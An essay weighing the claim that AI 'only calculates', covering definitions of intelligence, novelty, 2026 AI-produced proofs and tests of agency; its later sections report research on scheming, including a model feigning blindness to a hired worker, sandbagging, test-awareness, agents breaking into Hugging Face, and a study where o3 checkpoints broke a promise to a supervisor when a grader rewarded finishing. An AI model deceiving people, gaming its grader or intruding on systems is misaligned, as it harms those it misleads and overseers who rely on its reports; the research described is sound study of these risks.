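Kant distinguished organisms from machines partly because the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another. Hui thinks that machines acquired something of this organization with cybernetics, so critics can't dismiss them just by contrasting living things with machines. But he worries that recursive systems are absorbing more and more of social life, and he thinks that critics who treat machines as clockwork will miss this.

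Hui's argument works against the word "mechanical" but much less well against "calculating". In the 1930s, logicians including Kleene, a contributor to *Automata Studies*, used "recursive function" as an exact term for what can be calculated by following rules. A recursive machine is therefore a calculator in the fullest sense. Alombert can keep the word "automaton" as long as she doesn't rely on its usual association with clockwork.

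N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar who first trained as a chemist, goes further. In *Unthought* (2017) she defines cognition as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. Her definition doesn't require consciousness, and much of human cognition happens without it. She finds cognition in plants and in some technical systems, but not in an avalanche, which can't select among alternatives. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025) she includes language models. She thinks they have a world of their own, made of relations among words, but only a fragile grasp of what the words refer to, because they have no bodies.

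Hayles is a particularly awkward opponent for Alombert because both reject the idea that information can do without a body, which Hayles attacked in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). Hayles still credits machines with cognition, so accepting that the medium matters evidently doesn't rule that out.

Hayles and Alombert disagree about what it takes to interpret. A language model continues the word "bank" differently after "river" than after "loan", and by Hayles's standard this is already a simple kind of interpretation. Alombert wants there to be somebody for whom the word means something. Hayles's standard is useful for describing what the model does, but it is so easy to meet that a spam filter probably meets it too. Saying that a system has cognition in this sense therefore doesn't tell us much about what it can do.

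Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Yale, sides partly with each camp. In a 2023 article he described AI as agency without intelligence. He points out that the Dartmouth definition concerns behavior we would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving", and that a task that takes intelligence when a person does it may take none when a machine does. In an earlier article on GPT-3, he and Massimo Chiriatti asked who had mowed a lawn, Alice or a robot. The grass looks the same either way, but nobody concludes that the robot thinks like Alice. Floridi also attributes much of AI's success to people rearranging the world to suit machines, as in warehouses.

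His position allows for systems that do things in the world without having minds. Bodon takes a similar view, using the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016 after users deliberately trained it to. Bodon thinks we can't hold Tay morally responsible, but that it would be a mistake to overlook its capacity to act and the social role this gave it.

The lawn-mowing example favours Floridi's argument, because few people thought that mowing took much intelligence. The claim that "no intelligence was necessary" would be harder to accept if the robot had proved a difficult theorem. His point about warehouses also applies less well to a system that copes with surroundings nobody has arranged for it. Legg and Hutter would call such a system intelligent, while Floridi would say that it has a very capable form of agency. They might agree about everything the system can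 do and differ only over the word "intelligent". Alombert, who also objects to "agent", would accept neither description.

### Cochoy and Bonanni

The dispute reached a wider French readership in June 2025, when the online review AOC published an article "for anti-Luddism" by Franck Cochoy, a sociologist of markets at the University of Toulouse. Cochoy called it anthropocentric to deny AI an intelligence of the same kind as ours, and proposed that democracies welcome intelligent machines openly but cautiously. The writer Nicolas Bonanni criticized the article in lundimatin that September. In *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, Bonanni (2025) noted that Cochoy gives only one clear definition of intelligence, borrowed from the neuroscientist Anil Seth. That definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, is almost word for word Legg and Hutter's.

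Bonanni answers that "intelligence" has at least four meanings: a stock of knowledge, the power to understand, the capacity for effective action, and the aptitude for living in one's surroundings and with others, which he regards as partly ethical. Cicero used the Latin *intellegentia* to translate *noêsis*, the Greek word for the act of understanding, which is related to Stiegler's "noetic". Cochoy's definition covers effective action but leaves out understanding and ethics. Bonanni thinks machines will never have either, because they find correlations and can answer "how?" but never "why?".

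Bonanni blames an old habit of reducing people to calculators. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reason is nothing but reckoning, and economists later built theories on individuals who add up gains and losses. Bonanni argues that comparing machines with people lowers us to their level rather than raising them to ours. Anyone who agrees to be ranked with computers, even above them, may rank below them tomorrow, as happened to Kasparov.

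Bonanni's list supports his opponents' case more than he admits. Both the list and the dictionary he consulted include effective action, so people who call a capable machine intelligent are using an established sense of the word. His claim about "why?" is also weak. A chatbot can explain why a bridge collapsed, and its explanation may be correct. Bonanni can reply that the chatbot doesn't understand the explanation, but then he is no longer identifying something it can't do. Kasparov's defeat may be a reason to dislike such comparisons, but it doesn't make them false.

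He has a better argument when he asks whether a society that can destroy the Earth many times over with its nuclear weapons deserves to be called intelligent. We do sometimes refuse to call people intelligent when they pursue a mad end by clever means. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't allow for this, since it rates a policy by the rewards it collects, whatever they are given for. Russell would agree that the definition doesn't evaluate ends, but he would add that this makes it useful, because it lets us describe a machine that is very good at achieving something terrible.

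### Borrowed prestige

Critics most often object that functional definitions benefit from the prestige of the ordinary word. An engineer defines intelligence in terms of rewards, and then a sales department uses the same word with people who have never seen the definition. The underlying objection, which Alombert makes, is that such terms implicitly attribute mental and intellectual capacities to all sorts of devices.

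Legg and Hutter could reply that they borrowed nothing, since they built their definition from those of psychologists. But the psychologists were mostly describing people, in whom getting things done and understanding what one is doing usually go together. Machines may get things done without understanding, and we can't tell from earlier usage which of the two the word should refer to. The word "mother" raised a similar problem when doctors learned to implant one woman's egg in another. Until then, the woman who gave birth had always been the genetic mother as well, so nobody could tell from a dictionary which of the two women was the mother.

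A functional definition of intelligence is legitimate, provided that whoever uses it says so. The complaint about the word's prestige applies only to its use outside research. Physicists define work as force times distance, so a porter standing still with a heavy suitcase does no work on it. This is harmless because employers don't use that definition to set wages. Advertisers adopt "intelligence" from research papers much more readily, but that is a reason to correct the advertisements rather than drop the word.

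Someone who holds a functional definition of intelligence can also accept the demand, in the introduction to the conversation between Alombert and colleagues, that we examine what technologies do to people as well as how they perform. A high score on Legg and Hutter's scale is not a recommendation to use a system in schools.

### One score for everything

The objection that a single score brings back the single scale of intelligence applies only to Legg and Hutter's definition. They see an advantage in Υ allowing direct comparisons between agents "on a single scale", which Kelly said could not exist. Russell agrees with Kelly. He writes that a search engine remembers very well but can't plan, while a chess program plans very well but can't remember, and concludes that there will be no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence. McCarthy also denied that intelligence is a single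 thing.

If the three environments in the example with the buttons counted equally, the chess program would average 0.667 and the learner 0.567, so the chess program would rank higher even though neither policy has changed. The ranking depends on the weights, and the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, see no good reason for the ones that Legg and Hutter chose. They welcome the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments. But they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they point out that people disagree enormously about what is simple.

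Their alternative comes from decision theory. Nearly everyone agrees that people should avoid any action that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, but there is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions. Each of the two policies likewise does better than the other in some cases, so they can't be ranked without deciding how much weight to give each case.

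Chess would realistically take far more than 6 bits to describe. At 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 1 divided by a 1 with 301 zeros, so playing it perfectly would add practically nothing to a player's score. The same goes for tax law and surgery. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter expected reasonable languages to differ little, but each bit of difference doubles or halves a weight. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded that this makes the score entirely subjective.

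This is a serious defect in the formula, but it doesn't refute the informal definition. One can drop the weights and list what a system achieves in each environment. Legg and Hutter allowed for something like this when they wrote that an intelligence test might produce a list of numbers (a vector) instead of one value. The objection doesn't apply to McCarthy's and Russell's definitions, which never included a single score.

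Dominitz and Manski also show that a definition based on performance can serve sceptics, because it lets them name a task and predict how machines will do at it. They doubt that current machine learning is on course to outperform people when data are missing. Recent American election polls, for example, often get answers from fewer than 2 percent of the people they contact. Calling another million people at the same response rate won't reveal how the rest will vote. Any method, human or automatic, needs either a different kind of data or an assumption about them. Dominitz and Manski may turn out to be wrong, since a machine might find a source of data that nobody had thought of.

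## Whether calculation can produce anything new

Dominitz and Manski named a task and predicted that machines would do it badly. Alombert seldom makes such predictions, but one of her claims is about what machines produce and can be tested. In her essay on collective intelligence, she argues that language models remove everything singular and new because they tend toward the average of past texts and drop expressions that are too rare in the data to register. She thinks that invention always comes from an original interpretation of the past that departs from the norm, so a culture that leaves its writing to automata will slowly stop renewing itself.

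In the 2026 conversation, Alombert and colleagues discuss how a field sets off in a new direction, and her examples include a new style of painting, a new way of playing football and a new mathematical theorem. The theorem is the best test because people can check a proof without agreeing on whether they like it.

### Longo's hurricane

Giuseppe Longo makes a more technical version of the claim in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, arguing that developers have models draw their tokens at random to create an illusion of creativity. They can set a temperature and can also limit the draw to the *k* most likely tokens, or to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share.

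Longo compares the text a model generates to a hurricane. No two hurricanes are alike and nobody can predict their exact shape, but we don't call them creative. A model searches for the best path through an enormous network of correlations between words, with some randomness added from outside. People then find meaning in the text, as they might see an aunt's profile in a cloud. Longo thinks invention involves meaning and risk. A jazz singer takes a risk when she tries a new variation on a standard in front of an audience. The astronomers who first described the planets from the Sun's point of view took a greater risk, and he says no data could have implied their choice.

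Longo is right that chance alone isn't invention. But he also says that biological evolution produces real novelty, and evolution depends on chance mutations, most of which are useless or harmful. It produces novelty because some variants survive and others don't. He would answer that an organism has a history and a body, which a network of correlations lacks. That is a real difference, but we can't infer from it what a calculation can produce if something selects the good ones from its random variants.

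### Likely, average and checked

The average result and the most likely sequence can differ even with a coin, but the averages claim treats them as the same. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone tosses it ten times. On average there will be six heads, but the most likely single sequence is ten heads in a row, with a probability of $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 percent. Any particular sequence with six heads is about a fifth as likely, but there are 210 such sequences, and together they come up about a quarter of the time.

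A stranger sequence of tosses is still only a sequence of tosses. To get something worth having, the program needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. Take the formula

$$n^2 + n + 41$$

The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime, a number divisible only by 1 and itself, for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39. Anyone who generalized from those forty cases would conclude that it always gives a prime. But two programs can find a counterexample outside those cases if one proposes values of *n* at random and the other tries to divide the results. When the first program proposes 40, the second finds that the result, 1,681, is 41 × 41.

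Researchers can use a language model as the proposer. If it finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$$

The checker discards the failures, and the user sees the kind of improbable result that Alombert says the calculation eliminates. Reinforcement learning can then make the steps that led to that result more likely, so the model may need ten attempts next time instead of a thousand, and can go on to harder problems.

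However, if the model's chance of success on each attempt were one in a hundred billion billion, no practical number of attempts would help. And without a checker, the user would not know which of the 5,000 answers to believe.

### The theorems of 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed that the maximum could grow only slightly faster than *n*. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the key ingredients of the counterexample came from algebraic number theory, a distant field that studies factorization in extended number systems. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture.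 A machine that could only repeat the average of past opinion would have repeated that the conjecture was true.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and that it counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than hunt for exceptions as in the example with the primes. One manuscript concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the interesting zeros on a line with real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to exclude a strip of any fixed width. The mathematician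 Frank Calegari said that no one had imagined proving this without proving the whole hypothesis.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the whole hypothesis in November, working with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the formal proof he published, which runs to 17 million lines.

Two more results came out on October 26, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, it states that waves can focus very sharply but only for a short time, and it implies the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. The other was a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to set *n*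 yes-or-no switches so that every condition on a list holds. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed *c* above zero, any method must take at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst cases. The published record leaned heavily toward the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had relied on it, but the model proved it false.

In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that can be deformed continuously, but not smoothly, into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

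### What Lean checked and what people did

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. It accepted the proofs of local smoothing, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the central theorem about the four-dimensional sphere. Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean proof for only 42 percent of the problems in the October release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics.

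Lean verifies that a proof's conclusion follows, but someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the question mathematicians were asking. This is easy for the zeta function result because the statement is only nine lines long. The six December papers also go well beyond the theorem that Lean checked. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the formal proof gives one counterexample, whereas the papers argue that there are infinitely many.

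People chose the problems, built the system and wrote the mathematics it learned from. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, states that the system generated the arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says that almost all of the October results came from one agent and one prompt. But it published the prompts for only ten of them, and it says that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance went into that result. OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the work of explaining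 the refutation of the hypothesis.

None of this makes the averages claim true. Alombert gave a new theorem as an example of novelty, and automata that calculate have now produced hundreds. She uses a stricter idea of innovation in the conversation with her colleagues, where she says that ChatGPT isn't really innovative because people could already write novels and recipes, whereas Wikipedia made possible an encyclopedia with millions of contributors. Proving the local smoothing conjecture meets that stricter standard too, because nobody could do it before.

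Longo is in a more awkward position. Longo holds that every new proof in mathematics requires the invention of new concepts and structures. If so, the machines have invented concepts. If they haven't, he is wrong about what proofs require. He also wrote that language models can't produce proofs by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of a claim and derives an absurdity, because the chains of connections are too long. In Lean, though, "not P" is defined as "P leads to an absurdity". The proof that the new sphere is not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary one therefore has to do exactly that. (Logicians sometimes reserve "by contradiction" for a stricter pattern, but the chains are no shorter for that.)

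### Everyone gets the same metaphor

Alombert's claim is much stronger when applied to large numbers of texts. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some could ask a language model for ideas first. Readers rated the stories written with its help as more creative on average, especially those by less creative writers. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote unaided.

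Models resemble one another too. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with random sampling turned on. Most of the answers fell into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. The similarity is striking because the models come from competing companies, and it is close to what Alombert predicted.

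Training by graders is probably part of the reason. In the kettle example in the first section, rewarding a single odd word raised its probability to about two-thirds. A model that graders have rewarded for pleasing answers can settle on one pleasing answer in the same way. If this is right, the uniformity comes partly from how developers train the models, and they could reward variety instead. Alombert ought to welcome this, since she blames companies more than the technology.

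A statistician can forecast that 99 people in 100 will get up and go to work, but not that one of them will have a nightmare and decide to change his life. She argues that because people follow a program's suggestions, fewer will take an unusual step if software keeps suggesting the usual one.

So a machine can find a theorem that nobody had thought of and still give a thousand students the same metaphor. A theorem only has to be found once for everyone to use it, but a literature depends on its writers differing from one another. A checker that accepts or rejects one text at a time does nothing to produce that variety.

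### When models train on their own output

Alombert expects the problem to get worse as generated text fills the internet and developers train new models on it. She cites a paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a language model on real text, trained a second on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. The text got worse, and rare things disappeared first.

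Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and a program that has learned the frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 new sentences. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If each later program learns only from the 1,000 sentences the previous one wrote, a phrase that has vanished can't come back. After ten rounds the chance that it has gone is about 84 percent, even though every program learned the frequencies in its own training text perfectly.

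The calculation assumes that each round throws away the earlier sentences. If developers add the new sentences to the old ones, the original sentence stays in the pool and the phrase can't vanish, although it may become rarer. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two policies directly in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) and found that replacing the data made models steadily worse, while accumulating it kept the errors within bounds.

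Developers are closer to the second policy, since the books and web pages of 2020 still exist. They can also filter what they add. A machine-written proof that Lean has accepted is as sound as any other, and training on it shouldn't teach a model false mathematics. The danger is greater for kinds of writing that nobody checks, and for new human writing, which people might stop producing if it no longer pays. Alombert and colleagues compare this to overfarmed soil. The comparison is good because the problem lies in how people manage the data, not in a property of calculation.

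### A new theorem or a new frame

Critics could give up the claim about averages and still hold that proving something inside a fixed formal system is different from inventing a new way of seeing a subject. Newton, for example, wrote equations that covered both falling bodies and planets, rather than proving an existing conjecture about them.

Some mathematicians' remarks support this. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model behind the May result had not invented something "fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that one of the best theorems of his career was shockingly easy to prove, in a few pages, once the preliminaries were right, and that the hard part was finding the right definitions. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving human authors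 no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, and lists creating concepts and organizing a theory among the contributions that would still count.

The December papers contain a good example. One of the two routes to the result uses "lasagna modules", a device for telling four-dimensional spaces apart by the surfaces and knots one can draw in them. Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined these modules several years earlier. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted to see the model follow this program. On that route, people supplied the frame and the machine supplied the proof. (Lean has checked only the other route, which uses objects called monopoles.)

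However, an objection based on the words "fixed formal system" would also apply to almost everything mathematicians have published in the past hundred years, including the lasagna modules, because it could be written out from the standard axioms of set theory. New frames usually enter as new definitions within the old axioms, and a program can write definitions. The statements about whole numbers that Longo cites as formally unprovable, yet proved by people, are unprovable only from axioms much weaker than Lean's, such as those of elementary arithmetic.

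The model also produced some smaller inventions. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, explains that the proof of local smoothing depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The manuscript on the zeta function proves a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, although Leech and colleagues rate its originality low because it mainly makes two existing methods compatible. An auxiliary equation is a far smaller invention than Newton's, but it is hard to say where a useful trick ends and a new frame begins, and most mathematicians do work that is closer to the tricks.

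Longo can't require a machine to match Newton, because he says that everyone invents something new every day, even in response to small challenges. His jazz singer changes only a few notes. If that counts as new, a machine's equation that settles a 35-year-old conjecture should count too, unless the difference is what she feels while she sings. Longo does say that emotion and the sense of risk structure her invention. If that is the difference, his claim is about experience, and no theorem, concept or song that a machine produced could count against it.

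Critics who want their reply to be testable could say in advance what they would accept as new. One candidate is a definition that a system introduces without being asked and mathematicians then adopt for problems it was not designed to solve. This would take some years to judge, as it does for people's definitions. Another test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1905 and see whether it arrives at something like relativity. This would be quicker, but there may be too little text from the period, and the engineers would have to avoid giving the model hints.

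Critics can also cite the response to OpenAI's system solving the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in September that mathematicians said they weren't learning much from the solution. OpenAI itself has described its manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. Evidently, a proof can be new and correct without adding much to its readers' understanding. The theorems are still new, but this counts against treating a collection of theorems as a body of knowledge, which is roughly Stiegler's worry about analysis that outruns deliberation.

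### Where there is no checker

If novelty comes from proposing and checking, machines should do best where checking is easy and automatic, as in mathematics, and worse where it depends on judgment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe this pattern. They consider AI a transformative technology but see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

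METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

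This is better evidence for the critics than anything about next-word prediction, because designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth finding out, which Stiegler would have called a job for reason. But it is weak evidence that calculation can never do this. People can also act as checkers, though more slowly and at greater expense, and developers can train a model on their verdicts. The METR result is also one group's judgment of one set of designs, and the models that produced them had been getting better at most other things every few months. If METR's staff start using evaluations that a model designed, this evidence too will no longer support the critics.

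## Whether a calculating system can be an agent

The critics also doubt that machines have aims of their own. Alombert lists "agent" among the metaphors she considers misleading, but her objection applies more to some of the word's three meanings than to others.

In the software industry, an agent is a model that acts through tools in a loop, such as one that searches for a train to Lyon. In decision theory and much AI research, an agent is anything that pursues goals. In law and ethics, it is someone who can answer for their actions by giving reasons, accepting blame and making amends. A cat stalking a bird is an agent in the second sense but not the third, because it pursues a goal but isn't expected to justify itself. A model that uses a tool every morning to convert a price list into euros may fit the software definition without pursuing a goal.

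The critics don't deny that tool loops exist, and Alombert warns about their weaknesses, but they do deny that machines can answer for their acts. Canguilhem assumes that responsibility stays with people when he complains that they hide behind the machine, and Bodon refuses to hold the chatbot Tay responsible for its racist messages. The critics are less clear about goals. By Stiegler's definition of intelligence, even a bacterium can accomplish an aim. Simondon granted that a machine adjusts itself to a goal, but only one that somebody else has set. If "it only calculates" means that machines pursue no goals, experiments can test the claim, because a system that pursues a goal behaves differently from one that doesn't.

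### Moving the cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit, however, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

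Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading only 75 percent of the time and slides the opposite way the rest of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

The mouse has only a 30 percent chance of reaching the cheese if it heads left. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose 75 percent of the time, the chances for left and right swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice will then head left, while a clockwork mouse built to run right will still do so. Both would have headed right on the original ice, so nobody could have told them apart by watching them there.

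The mouse needs some way to find out about the change, such as repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are the aims those decisions serve.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a model with tools

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes once training is over.

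A chess program may or may not count as an agent, depending on how it is written. Answering different moves with different replies isn't enough, since a thermostat also responds to different temperatures. The test is whether the program would play differently if its own moves had different results. Suppose the organizers of a tournament announce that whoever gets checkmated wins. A program with the ordinary rules built into its code will keep protecting its king. A program that reads the rules from a file and searches through possible continuations will start exposing its king as soon as someone edits the file. Both programs only calculate, and they might have played identical games until then.

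Suppose someone asks a language model in a tool loop to free up space on a disk, but the delete command now only moves files to another folder on the same disk, and the model hasn't been told. The model issues the command, reads that the disk is as full as before, finds the folder and empties it. The text in front of the model has grown, and this does the same job as the mouse's repeated trials, though one could insist that the policy is frozen and fails because the model's parameters haven't changed. The operator could also tell the model what the command now does. Kenton and colleagues note that people can easily be told of such a change in ordinary language, and this is now true of language models too.

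I would therefore be wrong to call the loop a mere thermostat.

The loop passes the test for this task but might fail it for another. Passing doesn't show that the model has any goal that lasts beyond the task.

### Goals by degrees

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) think a yes-or-no test of agency is too crude and object that its result can depend on how a researcher draws the diagram. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram has a separate variable for its decision rule.

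They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a particular goal. For a single choice, the observer can use the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with each action's score being how well it serves the goal and the temperature set to fit the behavior as closely as possible. The measure is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(a) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

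where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the observer gave to the action the system took, *n* is the number of actions available, and 𝔼 means the average over many trials. Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. If it goes to the cheese every time, the measure is 1 bit. If it does so 80 percent of the time, the measure is 0.28 bits, and if it goes there only half the time, the measure is zero.

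A clockwork mouse that always runs right would also score a full bit if the cheese were always on the right, so using the measure still requires experiments that vary the cheese's position.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in this definition, and difficulties in looking for goals inside a network. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The observer does have to choose which goal to test and which actions to count, but two observers who make the same choices will get the same 0.28 bits. That is enough to compare two systems, or one system before and after training, but not to list all of a system's goals.

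### What the apes didn't say

Some researchers use much richer mental vocabulary than "goal", writing that models pretend or scheme (covertly and strategically pursue goals that people didn't intend). Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). All of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

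The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for even more from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but when he reviewed the recordings and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. One of Nim's "sentences" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. Terrace suggested that the apes had only learned to keep signing until they got a treat.

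Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in research on scheming. One is that it relies on anecdotes, such as the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested the website and had to do the browsing because the model couldn't.

Many studies also lack a proper control. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions incorrectly, and the models did. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary instruction-following.

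The third fault is weak theory, which lets an alarming scenario influence too much how people interpret a model's behavior. People call a model a threat if it switches between finishing its task and following an order to shut down, but nobody would care if similarly contradictory instructions made it switch between recommending two desserts.

Finally, researchers overinterpret their results. One group found that models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a network that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

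One likely reply is that a single example is enough when the worst case is catastrophic. They respond that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of wrong calls can show which. They concede a second reply, that models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, and accept that researchers should sometimes publish quickly. A third reply is that models' schemes appear in their chain of thought, the text a model produces before answering. They consider this suggestive, but say the text may only partly reflect how the model reached its answer.

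The tennis example holds for propensities, but a person deciding whether to connect a model to the internet also needs to know what it might do even once. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, who can play gangsters without being gangsters, but a model with working tools can do real damage while playing a role. Critics can no longer attribute all the evidence to contrived fictional scenarios, because OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026.

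Their position also differs from Alombert's because they accept mental terms for machines where experiments support them. Before calling a system deceptive, for example, they want evidence that it represents the truth while conveying something false. If applying such words to machines were a category mistake, no experiment could justify using them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

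*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to do what people intend or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both normally lead to the same behavior, because a good grader rewards what people intend.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents said, for instance, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones, while another copy's documents said the reverse. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Each set of documents had to include both preferences because, in early trials with only one, a model tended to infer that other people shared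 it.

They tested three such matters of style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. They used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Testing all six pairs of parties in both directions for each matter of style took 36 retrained models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence rose between the early and late checkpoints. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints weren't simply better at absorbing documents.

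The next experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and the last column is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in the other.

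| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it received any documents, so almost all of the difference came from the copy that learned that honesty was beneficial.

This experiment meets most of Summerfield and colleagues' demands. The researchers define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, compare matched conditions and report how often each result occurred, with about 300 trials per condition in the honesty test. Obedience does not explain the results well, since the late checkpoint mostly broke its promise even when the documents stated that the company's leaders wanted honesty. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party,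 and it usually identified that party.

The main weakness is that the trend comes from a single training run. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues' results don't require "belief" to mean more than information that the model acts on.

### Replaying an attack

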